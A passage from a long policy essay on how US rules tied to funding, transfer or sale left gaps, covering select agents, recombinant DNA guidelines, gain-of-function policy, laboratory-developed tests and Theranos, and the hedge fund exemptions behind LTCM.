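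The larger limitation is that the rules apply only to listed agents, which do not include HIV or the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. In a later review, GAO contrasted this with Great Britain and Canada, where regulators cover all potentially hazardous pathogens in laboratories. Those countries set up oversight after safety accidents, whereas the American programme began out of fear of terrorism and so focused on microbes that could be used as weapons. When GAO examined the spread of high-containment laboratories in 2007, it found much more information about those that had registered or took federal money than about the rest.

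### Recombinant DNA and the power of the grant

The funding trigger is twenty years older than the transfer rule. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and to copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a cancer gene or antibiotic resistance and then escape. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, and the next year participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on principles for resuming them.

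The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned experiments to one of four levels of physical containment according to their risk, from ordinary bench practice to sealed laboratories, and banned a few experiments outright. They also gave local committees a role in checking facilities, and these committees developed into today's institutional biosafety committees.

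NIH has no general power over laboratories it does not fund, so it made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants. A drug company that paid for its own experiments could ignore the guidelines without breaking any law.

In 1977 a federal interagency committee reviewed existing statutes, including the new Toxic Substances Control Act. It concluded that no law or combination of laws would clearly cover all recombinant DNA work, and recommended new legislation. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the field, and Representative Paul Rogers sponsored a bill to extend federal standards to private laboratories. Both proposals got through committee, but neither chamber passed a bill.

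The bills failed partly because the danger seemed to be shrinking. Experiments suggested that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories could not easily survive in the human gut or be turned into something that spread disease. Scientists who had called for caution in 1974 now lobbied against a statute, arguing that it would fix rules in law just as the evidence was changing. Supporters of the bills also disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules, and Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in the autumn of 1977. The private sector therefore stayed outside the rules. No recombinant organism has since caused the kind of epidemic people feared, which supports the opponents' view of the risk but does not show that every organism someone might later make would be safe.

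NIH offered industry a voluntary scheme instead. By 1980 a section of the guidelines let companies submit their plans for review, with protection for trade secrets, and register their local safety committees. Several companies did so. They had reasons to cooperate, since a public accident might have revived the bills in Congress and they would need federal approval for their drugs anyway. But NIH could not punish a company that broke its promises or compel one to submit a project, so through the scheme it learned only about companies that chose to take part.

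Private funding sometimes helped a firm less than the way the guidelines classified its DNA. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene took its work to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the guidelines demanded the strictest containment for that experiment. A team from the City of Hope medical centre and Genentech, a new Californian company, succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently than genes taken from human tissue.

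### The Cambridge ordinance

Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted recombinant DNA research, though Congress would not. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments of this kind, and some of its biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July the city council temporarily halted the riskier work. The council also appointed a review board of residents, most of whom had no scientific training, to decide whether the research was safe enough for the city.

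The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council passed an ordinance to that effect in February. The ordinance applied to recombinant DNA research within the city limits, whoever paid for it, so a private company in Cambridge had to follow by law guidelines that it could treat as advice almost anywhere else. A few other towns and the states of New York and Maryland followed.

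Scientists had feared that local rules would drive research away. In 1981 Cambridge revised its ordinance to deal with commercial laboratories and large-scale production. Biogen opened there soon afterwards, and the city became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. This growth cannot be credited to the ordinance, because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway, but the ordinance did not keep them out. A European directive on contained use later applied the same principle to genetically modified microbes across whole countries.

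### How far a funding condition can spread

Over time NIH broadened the trigger for its guidelines. An institution that receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research must now apply them to all such research it conducts or sponsors, including projects that a company or charity pays for. A university with one such grant may therefore have to put hundreds of privately funded experiments before its biosafety committee, while a company with no NIH grant still has no such duty.

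TSCA covers part of the remainder. Since 1997 EPA has treated microbes that combine genetic material from different genera as new chemicals under the statute, so a firm must usually notify the agency before using one commercially. TSCA exempts contained research on these microbes.

NIH may soon replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a biosafety policy that would cover all biological hazards, not just recombinant and synthetic DNA, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The committees that oversee engineered pathogens would also oversee natural ones. NIH took comments until 19 October.

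### Risky pathogen research in 2025 and 2026

The funding trigger has also shaped policy on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. The debate over these experiments became public in 2011, when two teams with NIH funding altered bird flu so it could pass through the air between ferrets. Critics said such work might start a pandemic, while supporters said it could help scientists recognise a coming one. Successive administrations responded with special reviews and, from 2014 to 2017, a pause in funding for some experiments.

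President Donald Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, stated its aim in terms of federally funded research, which should benefit Americans without endangering the country. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a new policy. To address the gap this left, the order also gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy to govern, limit and track certain research done without federal funding, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. If they lacked the necessary powers, they were to propose legislation.

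The policy for federally funded work arrived in July 2026 and replaced one from 2024, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026), a page by the health department's preparedness office. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) sets out the main terms, under which the government will not fund work on a biological agent or toxin if the work could have "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines or drugs, and recreating one that has died out. Earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, but this one applies to any agent that meets the description. A single independent board will review doubtful cases for all federal agencies.

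The U.S. Government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) is broader than the select agent rules in that it can cover new or unlisted microbes, but its scope table limits it to federally funded research. Institutions that take federal money will also have to monitor certain research that the government does not fund, according to Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*. An institution that breaches the policy can lose its federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years.

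*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that in September 2026 the US government was still planning legislation on privately funded work, sixteen months after an order with a six-month deadline. Congress would have to pass that legislation. The administration could set terms for federal grants without Congress, and drawing them up took fourteen months.

Two of the prohibited kinds of research show the difference in practice. The policy bars federal money for reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. Even a privately funded laboratory would have to register before possessing the reconstructed 1918 virus, because it is a select agent. The policy also bars money for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, which some scientists fear could threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has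 made such a microbe, so no list of existing pathogens includes it, and no government has banned the research by law. A private American laboratory could therefore pursue this research, although a university with a federal grant may not.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter oversight, also has doubts about this policy. In comments relayed by 虎嗅网, he said it was so uncertain in practice that it could prove both too lax and too strict. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. If they are right, the trigger heavily burdens some fairly safe public projects but does not cover dangerous private ones.

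The same division affects the trade in synthetic DNA. Suppliers can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens, and a new federal policy sets up screening for federally funded science. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, calls the system workable but points out that only Congress can extend it to other customers.

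### Reedley: a laboratory found by its garden hose

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people working among freezers, laboratory equipment and nearly a thousand caged mice. The tenant, Prestige Biotech, had taken over the stock of a bankrupt company that sold pregnancy and Covid-19 tests. It had no licence for the laboratory. Labels on the containers listed at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV, malaria and the tuberculosis bacterium.

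None of those three is a select agent, so holding them did not require federal registration. Nobody has reported that the company held a federal research grant, so the NIH guidelines did not apply either. CDC visited in May 2023 and found no sign of select agents, but it relied on labels and did not test the contents. A House committee later criticised CDC for not testing, partly because a witness had seen a freezer marked "Ebola", and Ebola virus is a select agent. The authorities have since destroyed the material, so nobody can now establish what all of it was.

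State licensing, workplace safety, waste disposal and building rules all still applied to the site, and local officials used court warrants to search and clear it. In 2023 federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the business, Jia Bei Zhu, over the sale of unapproved Covid tests and false statements to investigators. None of the charges was for keeping pathogens in a warehouse. As with GenX, a regulator had powers it could have used earlier if it had known where to look. Officials reported no outbreak linked to the site, so the Reedley case shows how long such a laboratory can go unnoticed but gives little evidence of how often one causes harm.

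### LLRICE601: a trial rice in the food supply

Biology poses a problem that chemical law faces only in part, because organisms reproduce. A firm can abandon a product and still lose control of it. This happened with LLRICE601, a long-grain rice that Aventis CropScience had genetically modified to survive a weedkiller. The company and its partners grew it in small American field trials between 1998 and 2001 and then dropped it. Bayer, a German chemical and drug company, bought the business in 2002 and never sold the rice.

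In 2006 tests found traces of it in ordinary American long-grain rice. Bayer told the US Department of Agriculture on 31 July, and the department announced the discovery on 18 August. Food regulators saw no danger to health, but the rice was illegal in most export markets, and importers did not wait for a fuller assessment. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, the European Union demanded tests on every shipment, and prices fell sharply. An estimate that Greenpeace commissioned in 2007 put the worldwide cost at about $740 million to $1.3 billion. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 farmers.

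The department's rules covered field trials years before any sale, because they applied when anyone released certain genetically modified plants into the environment, moved them between states or imported them. For most low-risk crops, including this one, a developer could use a short procedure that required it to notify the department beforehand and meet a set of performance standards. The developer had to keep the seed from mixing with other plant material and ensure that neither the crop nor its offspring would persist after the trial, but it could choose how to do so.

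Although the duties were adequate on paper, some of the rice got into the breeding stock of at least one commercial variety, Cheniere, which a Louisiana research station had developed at a site also used for trials. The department investigated for fourteen months and could not determine whether pollen had drifted or someone had mixed up seed. Key records no longer existed, and the rules had not required anyone to keep them for so long. The department closed the case in October 2007 without penalising Bayer. It had already approved LLRICE601 for unrestricted growing, three months after announcing the contamination, on the ground that the rice closely resembled two previously approved varieties.

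Congress told the department in 2008 to improve its rules on records and on keeping samples from trials. A full revision of the regulations took until 2020, and in December 2024 a federal court struck it down, bringing the older rules back into force.

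## How did medical tests used inside one laboratory stay outside device law?

An American company that sells a blood-test kit to hospitals usually needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. A hospital laboratory that designs a similar test and runs it only on the samples it receives has rarely needed either. For decades the FDA said it could regulate such tests but mostly chose not to. In 2024 it decided to start regulating them, and in March 2025 a federal court ruled that Congress had never given it that power.

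FDA's main powers over devices come from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Congress passed them after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, had reached millions of women without government review. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of high-risk devices must submit evidence of safety and effectiveness and wait for approval. Makers of medium-risk devices usually have to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

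The equivalence route has a deployment trigger, because the maker must notify FDA before introducing the device into interstate commerce "for commercial distribution". FDA's regulations do not count a transfer between two sites of the same company as commercial distribution, so laboratories could argue that they never distributed a test that stayed in the building. FDA interpreted "commercial distribution" to mean being on the market, which would include a test that a laboratory offers to outside doctors.

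FDA traditionally defines a laboratory-developed test as one that a single certified laboratory designs, makes and uses. The Congressional Research Service gives as examples some genomic tests for cancer and most screening tests for newborns. In 1976, specialists in one hospital typically carried out such tests by hand and in small numbers, according to Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a legal analysis of the 2025 judgment. FDA saw little reason to spend its staff on them and left them alone. But large commercial laboratories now receive blood and tissue samples from all over the country, so an in-house test can affect as many patients as a kit on general sale.

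### What laboratory inspectors check

A separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), covers the laboratories themselves. Congress passed it after careless laboratories had missed cancers on Pap tests, which check cells from the cervix for abnormalities. The pathologist Sundling (2026) recounts in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* that the rules that followed limited how many slides one person could examine.

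CLIA applies whether or not a test is sold. Any facility that examines human samples for diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate, whether it uses bought kits or its own methods. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services administers the law. A laboratory that performs complex tests must have a director who is a physician or has a relevant doctorate. The laboratory must also run quality controls and undergo regular inspections. Several times a year, it must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends it samples whose contents that body already knows.

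A laboratory that wants to use a test FDA has not cleared must also establish the test's accuracy, precision and other performance figures itself, as Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) explains. These figures concern analytical validity, meaning whether the test correctly measures its target substance or gene. CLIA does not address clinical validity, meaning whether the result correctly identifies or predicts a patient's condition. CMS does not have to review the laboratory's evidence before the first patient gets a result.

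A test can do well on the first kind of validity and badly on the second. In 2008 the laboratory company LabCorp began offering OvaSure, which measured six proteins in blood to detect early ovarian cancer. In the study behind it, the test identified about 95 per cent of women with cancer and correctly cleared about 99.4 per cent of those without. But the disease is rare. If one woman in 2,500 has it, screening 100,000 women would find 38 of the 40 cancers and give roughly 600 healthy women a positive result. Only about 6 per cent of the women who tested positive would have cancer, even if the laboratory measured all six proteins perfectly. A woman with a false positive might have her ovaries removed unnecessarily.

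### From enforcement discretion to the 2024 rule

FDA told the court that it had claimed authority over these tests continuously since 1977. The judge found no such claim before 1992, when the agency made it in a draft policy. Laboratories objected, and FDA did not finalise the draft. It assured them it did not intend to use the authority routinely. It repeated the claim in 1996 and 1997, again without enforcing it against most tests.

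In 2014 FDA published draft guidance that would have phased in device requirements for laboratory-developed tests over nine years. A House of Representatives committee told the agency in 2016 to stop and work with Congress on a new law, and FDA shelved the guidance the following January. The leading bill, the VALID Act, would have created a separate category for diagnostic tests, covering both commercial kits and laboratories' own tests. In 2022 a Senate committee added it to legislation that Congress had to pass so that FDA could keep collecting industry fees, but negotiators removed it. The rival VITAL Act, which would have put laboratory-developed tests under CLIA alone, also failed. The health department's lawyers had questioned FDA's authority over these tests in a 2020 memo.

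FDA then acted without Congress. Its May 2024 rule added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the regulatory definition of a diagnostic product. The agency estimated that the change would affect 79,114 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories and about 10,000 new tests a year, at a total cost of between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades.

FDA kept a good deal of enforcement discretion under the rule. It said, without binding itself, that it would generally not demand premarket review of tests already in use, as long as laboratories did not change them much. It made similar non-binding allowances for tests approved by New York State, tests resembling those of 1976, and some tests that met an otherwise unmet need.

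### The court's reasoning

Two associations of laboratories and pathologists sued, along with a laboratory company and a pathologist. Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas decided the case on the meaning of "device". The statute lists instruments, machines, implants, reagents and similar "articles", all of them physical things. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service that trained staff perform for a particular doctor and patient. He compared it to reading an X-ray, where the machine is a device but the radiologist's interpretation is a service that FDA does not regulate.

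FDA replied that the reagents, instruments and other parts work together as a physical system, which is a device no matter who assembles it. The judge distinguished a set of articles packaged for distribution, such as a Covid-19 test kit, from tools that laboratory staff bring together temporarily to provide a service. He thought that FDA's reading would make almost any medical procedure count as making a device.

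He also reasoned that if FDA had been able to regulate these tests since 1976, Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA as a separate law on them in 1988. FDA answers that CLIA covers how well staff perform a test, while device law covers whether the test's design yields a meaningful result. This is a strong policy argument, because a CLIA inspector would not see the OvaSure arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence that Congress intended this division.

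FDA's decades of restraint counted against it. Breaches of device law can be crimes, so FDA's position implied that tens of thousands of laboratory professionals had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by FDA's choice not to enforce it. The judge found this implausible. Papagiannopoulos thinks FDA might have won before June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

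The judgment does not put everything a laboratory makes for itself outside device law. An X-ray machine is still a device under the judge's comparison, and a laboratory that built its own analyser would seem to have built an instrument. FDA might still struggle to show that such a machine was in commercial distribution, but that is a different argument from the one the judge accepted.

The judge also defined the tests at issue as those that professionals develop and perform "within a single clinical laboratory". Rubrum Advising's *A Court Vacates the LDT Rule, But Questions Remain for Test Developers* notes that this leaves out the business arrangements behind many tests. One such test was LabCorp's OvaSure. FDA objected to it in 2008, partly because researchers at Yale had designed it rather than LabCorp, and LabCorp withdrew it within weeks. It is unclear whether the agency could make the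 same objection now.

In *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule*, Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud (2025) expect challenges to FDA's regulation of other services, and Papagiannopoulos suggests that these could include diagnostic software and AI. A hospital might argue that running its own diagnostic program is like reading an X-ray. But Congress amended the device law in 2016 to exclude certain kinds of medical software, which would have been unnecessary if no software could be a device. The reasoning also depends on one statute's definition of "device", so it would not help a chemical firm under a law that applies to anyone who manufactures a substance.

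### How good are the tests?

In 2015 the FDA published twenty case studies of laboratory-developed tests that it said had caused or might have caused harm. The cases included ovarian cancer screening and a test for a variant of the KIF6 gene that early research had linked to heart disease and to how well patients responded to statins. A pooled analysis of 19 studies later found no link between the variant and heart disease, so a laboratory could detect the variant correctly and still give patients useless advice.

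FDA chose the twenty cases to support its argument, and so few examples among tens of thousands of tests cannot show how often the tests fail. Molecular pathologists argued in a published rebuttal that FDA review would not have prevented many of the problems. Better figures are hard to get because laboratories did not routinely have to report errors in these tests to FDA, so the agency lacked the data it needed to justify asking for error reports.

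FDA got a larger sample during the pandemic, when laboratories had to apply for emergency authorisation of their Covid-19 tests. FDA officials reported in 2020 that 82 of the first 125 applications for molecular tests had design or validation problems. This is the best evidence that outside review finds problems that laboratories miss, because FDA did not pick the applications for their faults. However, a problem could be a missing experiment rather than a wrong result, and laboratories were working in a hurry on a new virus. The count does not show how many patients would have received wrong results, or whether commercial manufacturers would have done better.

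On the other side, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), one of the plaintiffs, cites years of good results in proficiency testing. In the most direct comparison, Kim and colleagues (2018) analysed 6,897 responses from laboratories that had tested standard samples for mutations in three cancer genes. Laboratories using their own tests and those using FDA-approved kits were both right more than 97 per cent of the time. Over 60 per cent of the laboratories with approved kits had modified them, for instance to accept other kinds of sample. Strict enforcement of device law would therefore have applied to many laboratories that thought they were using approved products.

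Results were less reassuring in a 2022 pilot study, in which 19 laboratories tested engineered samples and many missed mutations that an approved test was designed to find. Defenders of the laboratories reanalysed the data and blamed much of the discrepancy on the engineered samples.

These findings are compatible with FDA's case studies. Proficiency testing measures whether a laboratory finds a known mutation in a known sample, and the three genes in Kim's study already had an established use in choosing cancer drugs. The results are good evidence that competent laboratories can match approved kits for well-understood tests, but not evidence about a test like KIF6, where the laboratory gives the doctor a wrong interpretation of the result.

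### Theranos and its own machines

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003, promised to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. It kept its analyser, the Edison, in its own laboratory rather than selling it, and from 2013 sold test results to the public, mainly through Walgreens pharmacies. Keeping the machines in-house let it offer the tests as laboratory-developed tests, without FDA review. FDA cleared one Theranos test, for a herpes virus, in July 2015.

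Theranos used the Edison for only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it offered. It ran the rest on other firms' machines, some of which it had adapted to take diluted fingertip samples. In a study published in 2016, researchers in New York had 60 healthy adults tested by Theranos and two large competitors. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the competitors did.

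CLIA applied to Theranos throughout. An inspector visited in 2013, but staff did not show the inspector the room with the Edisons, according to the journalist John Carreyrou. In September 2015 a former employee, Erika Cheung, complained to CMS, and the next month Carreyrou published his first article on the company in the *Wall Street Journal*. CMS inspectors arrived that autumn and found faults that put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos voided two years of Edison results, and in July 2016 CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. The company later agreed to refund customers in Arizona $4.65 million. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

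The laboratory law was strong enough for regulators to close Theranos, but they acted more than two years after the first customers had their blood drawn, and after an employee had complained. A premarket review would have required evidence for each fingertip test before anyone relied on it. Fraud could still have gone undetected, because FDA works largely from data that the applicant supplies.

FDA found one way to intervene. In 2015 its inspectors classed the small tube that held the fingertip blood sample as an uncleared medical device, because Theranos was shipping it between states. The Edison analyser, on which the accuracy of the results also depended, stayed in the laboratory.

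### Speed, rare diseases and cost

Laboratories say they can change a test within weeks when doctors learn something new about a disease, and that waiting for FDA would keep outdated tests in use. Covid-19 is a good example. In February 2020 the emergency rules required laboratories to get FDA's authorisation for Covid-19 tests, which they had not needed for most other in-house tests. The only test then authorised was the government's own, and it had a faulty component. Some laboratories had working alternatives but could not offer them until FDA relaxed its policy on 29 February, and meanwhile the virus spread largely unmeasured. FDA found faults in many of the applications it reviewed that year, but requiring review also delayed testing by weeks at the start.

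For a rare disease, companies may not find it worthwhile to develop a kit, and a specialist laboratory may be the only place that offers a test. If each test needed a costly application, the laboratory might drop those it runs only a few dozen times a year. FDA conceded that its rule might raise prices and leave laboratories with less money to develop tests. It responded with the allowance for unmet needs, but this covered only laboratories that belonged to the health system treating the patient, so it would not have helped a children's hospital that sent samples to an independent specialist laboratory.

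New York has long required laboratories anywhere in the country to submit evidence on their in-house tests before testing samples from the state, and the large national laboratories do so. Contractors for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, also examine the evidence for many molecular tests before agreeing to pay for them. Outside review is evidently possible without shutting down the industry, although a laboratory with few customers in New York can avoid the state's review by not accepting samples from there.

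### Since the judgment

The government did not appeal. In September 2025, FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* restored the earlier wording of the regulation. A trial court's opinion does not bind other courts, but Papagiannopoulos concludes that its reasoning leaves FDA little room to try again without new legislation.

Attention has moved to CLIA. In July 2026 CMS and CDC asked for comments on updating the CLIA regulations, many of which have hardly changed since 1992. Their questions covered how laboratories validate their own tests and use AI to interpret results. In its response, the Association for Molecular Pathology asked CMS to require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of every test they develop, and argued that existing law already allows CMS to do so. The association had just defeated FDA's rule and was now asking CMS to fill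 the main gap this left, but with laboratories assembling the evidence and no premarket review by FDA.

The *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2026, takes a similar approach. It would keep laboratory-developed tests out of device law but forbid a laboratory to perform one for patients without reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity. This duty would depend on performing the test, so it would apply even if the laboratory sold nothing. Laboratories would also have to report serious errors and enter their tests in a central database.

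The bill requires less of laboratories than this outline suggests. A published article or a set of case histories could be enough to support clinical validity, and outside review would be optional. A laboratory would have 30 days after first using a new test on patients to enter it in the database. An outside reviewer who concluded that a test would probably cause serious harm would tell the government only if the laboratory did not stop performing the test within ten days. A test would also count as in-house across all suitably certified laboratories with the same parent company.

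CMS has meanwhile proposed to stop requiring board certification for scientists with doctorates who direct high-complexity laboratories. ADLM (2026), a professional association for laboratory medicine, opposes the change. Under CLIA, much depends on the director's judgement, because nobody else has to approve a new in-house test.

### The European conditions

The EU's 2017 regulation on diagnostic devices covers in-house tests even though nobody has placed them on the market, because it treats a device that a health institution makes and uses itself as having been put into service. It exempts the institution from most of the requirements, including outside certification, if the institution meets a list of conditions.

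The test must still satisfy the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The institution must work under a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the test, review experience from its clinical use and correct any faults. It must also give the national authority information on request. It may not transfer the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. For tests in the highest risk class, such as those screening donated blood for HIV, it must also keep detailed documents on design and performance.

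The most disputed condition requires the institution to justify why no equivalent product on the market could meet its patients' needs as well as its own test. Laboratories can still use their own tests for rare diseases, where there is often no commercial product, but a laboratory with a cheap and reliable method might have to switch to a commercial kit. The EU has postponed this condition until the end of 2030, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rules on in-house devices.

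## What happened when financial rules exempted private investment firms?

Congress built American securities law around dealings with the public. A company must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, any offer of shares to the public before making it, and must disclose information about its business. For decades, investment firms that raised money privately could avoid most of this oversight, however much they managed. One of them, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), nearly collapsed in 1998, and its banks had to rescue it. In 2010 Congress removed the exemption that most of these firms relied on, but it kept one for family offices, which manage a single family's wealth. In 2021 a family office called Archegos defaulted, and its banks lost about $10 billion.

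These firms are a looser comparison than a chemical plant or a hospital laboratory because they traded every day with outside banks rather than using an unreleased product of their own. Those trades could spread their losses to other firms. The controls on trading software and risk models that financial firms build for themselves are a closer comparison. The private firms are still worth studying because their exemption depended on whom they dealt with, not on how much damage they could do.

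### Who counts as the public?

The Securities Act of 1933 exempts share offers "not involving any public offering" but does not define the phrase. Ralston Purina, which made animal feed and cereals and had about 7,000 employees, relied on this exemption when it sold nearly $2 million of stock to its staff between 1947 and 1951. The company agreed that an offer to all its employees would be public, but said it had offered the shares only to "key employees". It used the term for anyone with special responsibility or influence, including people who were ambitious, sympathetic to management and likely to be promoted. The buyers included an electrician, a stenographer and a bakeshop foreman.

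In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company. The Securities Act exists to give investors the information they need, so the Court asked whether the employees who were offered stock needed its protection. It held that an offer is private if the people who receive it can "fend for themselves", as senior executives could if their jobs already gave them the information that registration would disclose. Ralston Purina had not shown that its electricians and stenographers had such access. The Court put the burden of proof on the company and treated its good motives as irrelevant. It also rejected the SEC's proposal to base the test on the number of people, because an offer can be public even if it goes to only a few.

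Ralston Purina had presented the sale as an internal matter, but the Court focused on the position of the people affected. Because there had been a sale, the Court only had to decide whether the buyers were members of the public. The case therefore does not show that a judge would apply a sale trigger where nothing is sold.

### Fifteen clients, any number of investors

The Investment Company Act of 1940 regulates funds that pool investors' money. It in effect bars a mutual fund, the kind sold to ordinary savers, from borrowing more than a third of its total assets, so a fund with $100 million of investors' money can hold about $150 million of assets. The Act exempts a fund that makes no public offering and has at most 100 owners. Since 1996 it has also exempted private funds that admit only wealthy investors, such as people with at least $5 million of investments. Hedge funds are private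 funds that use these exemptions and trade actively, often with borrowed money.

The Investment Advisers Act regulates the people who manage the money. Until 2011 it exempted advisers who had fewer than fifteen clients over the previous twelve months and did not present themselves to the public as advisers. In 1970 Congress withdrew the exemption from advisers of registered funds. The SEC's *Registration Under the Advisers Act of Certain Hedge Fund Advisers* (2004) explains that exempt advisers did not have to identify themselves to the SEC or keep the prescribed business records, and that the SEC had no power to inspect them. Only the rules against fraud still applied. In the SEC's view, Congress had seen no federal interest in advisers with so few clients, whose activities were unlikely to affect national markets.

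The Act did not say how to count clients when an adviser ran a pooled fund. In 1985 the SEC let advisers count a whole partnership as one client, as long as they managed it to meet the partnership's objectives rather than each investor's. An adviser could then run fourteen funds with 100 investors each, managing 1,400 people's money, and still have only fourteen clients. Having few clients had become a poor indicator that an adviser's business was small, partly because of the SEC's own rule.

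### Long-Term Capital Management

LTCM opened in 1994 and managed its main fund from Connecticut. Its partners included well-known traders and financial economists, and the fund earned about 40 per cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) is the fullest official account of what followed. It was written by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, whose members were the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

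Many of LTCM's trades were bets that the prices of similar assets would move closer together. If one bond is slightly cheaper than a nearly identical one, a trader can buy the first, borrow and sell the second, and profit as the gap closes. The gap is usually small, so the trade pays well only with a lot of borrowed money. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital to $4.8 billion. It did not shrink its positions to match.

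By 31 August 1998 LTCM held more than $125 billion of assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year and over 50 times the $2.3 billion of capital it had left. At 25 to 1, a 4 per cent fall in the value of the assets wipes out the capital. LTCM also had derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a combined face value of more than $1.4 trillion. Face value greatly overstates the money at stake, because two firms that swap interest payments on $100 million exchange only the interest. But it gives some idea of how many contracts other firms would have had to replace if LTCM had failed.

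On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily traded assets, and the price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow instead widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August. Its positions were too large to sell quickly without further losses, and its trading partners wanted as much collateral as they could get. On 23 September fourteen firms, meeting at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund.

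They paid because a default would probably have cost them more. LTCM had borrowed from about 75 firms against securities and had private derivatives contracts with about 50. Most held collateral for what LTCM owed them at current prices. But after a default they would all have had to sell that collateral and replace their contracts at the same time, when few people were buying. Prices would have fallen further, causing losses even at firms that had never dealt with LTCM. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion.

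Those losses did not happen. LTCM met every demand for more collateral before its rescue. The working group concluded that a sudden liquidation could have reduced the large securities firms' earnings but would not have threatened their solvency. The episode is therefore good evidence that an exempt firm can endanger others, but weaker evidence that LTCM would have brought down the financial system.

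### How much did the exemptions matter?

Despite its exempt status, LTCM had to report to the CFTC because its fund traded futures. In 1998 it was the most highly leveraged large hedge fund reporting to that agency. But each annual filing showed the fund's finances at only one date. The CFTC's daily data covered trades on American futures exchanges, where LTCM's positions were unlikely to cause much disruption, and revealed little about private contracts such as swaps.

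Registration as an adviser would have opened LTCM's records to SEC inspectors, but the Advisers Act sets no limit on how much a fund may borrow. The Investment Company Act does limit borrowing, and its limit would have made LTCM's strategy impossible. But regulation did not always keep borrowing low. The five largest American investment banks, which were subject to federal oversight, had assets averaging 27 times their capital at the end of 1998.

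LTCM's lenders, many of them regulated, could have restrained it. But they accepted financial statements that showed little about its risks, because they admired its partners and wanted its business. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that regulators had focused on individual firms and markets and failed to examine the connections between industries.

The working group chose not to recommend direct regulation of hedge funds, which it thought would be costly and might drive the funds offshore. It asked instead for large funds to publish more about their risks and for banks to lend more carefully. It also argued against narrowing the fifteen-client exemption, because hedge funds were hard to define and the Advisers Act protected clients, who in this case were rich enough to look after themselves.

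The same report contains the best reply to that argument. The working group observed that a firm has good reason to protect its own capital but no reason to take less risk for the sake of other firms. In 1998 LTCM's investors could perhaps fend for themselves, in the Supreme Court's phrase, but others were also in danger. Better protection for clients would have done little to help a bank that had never dealt with the fund but was caught in the same falling market.

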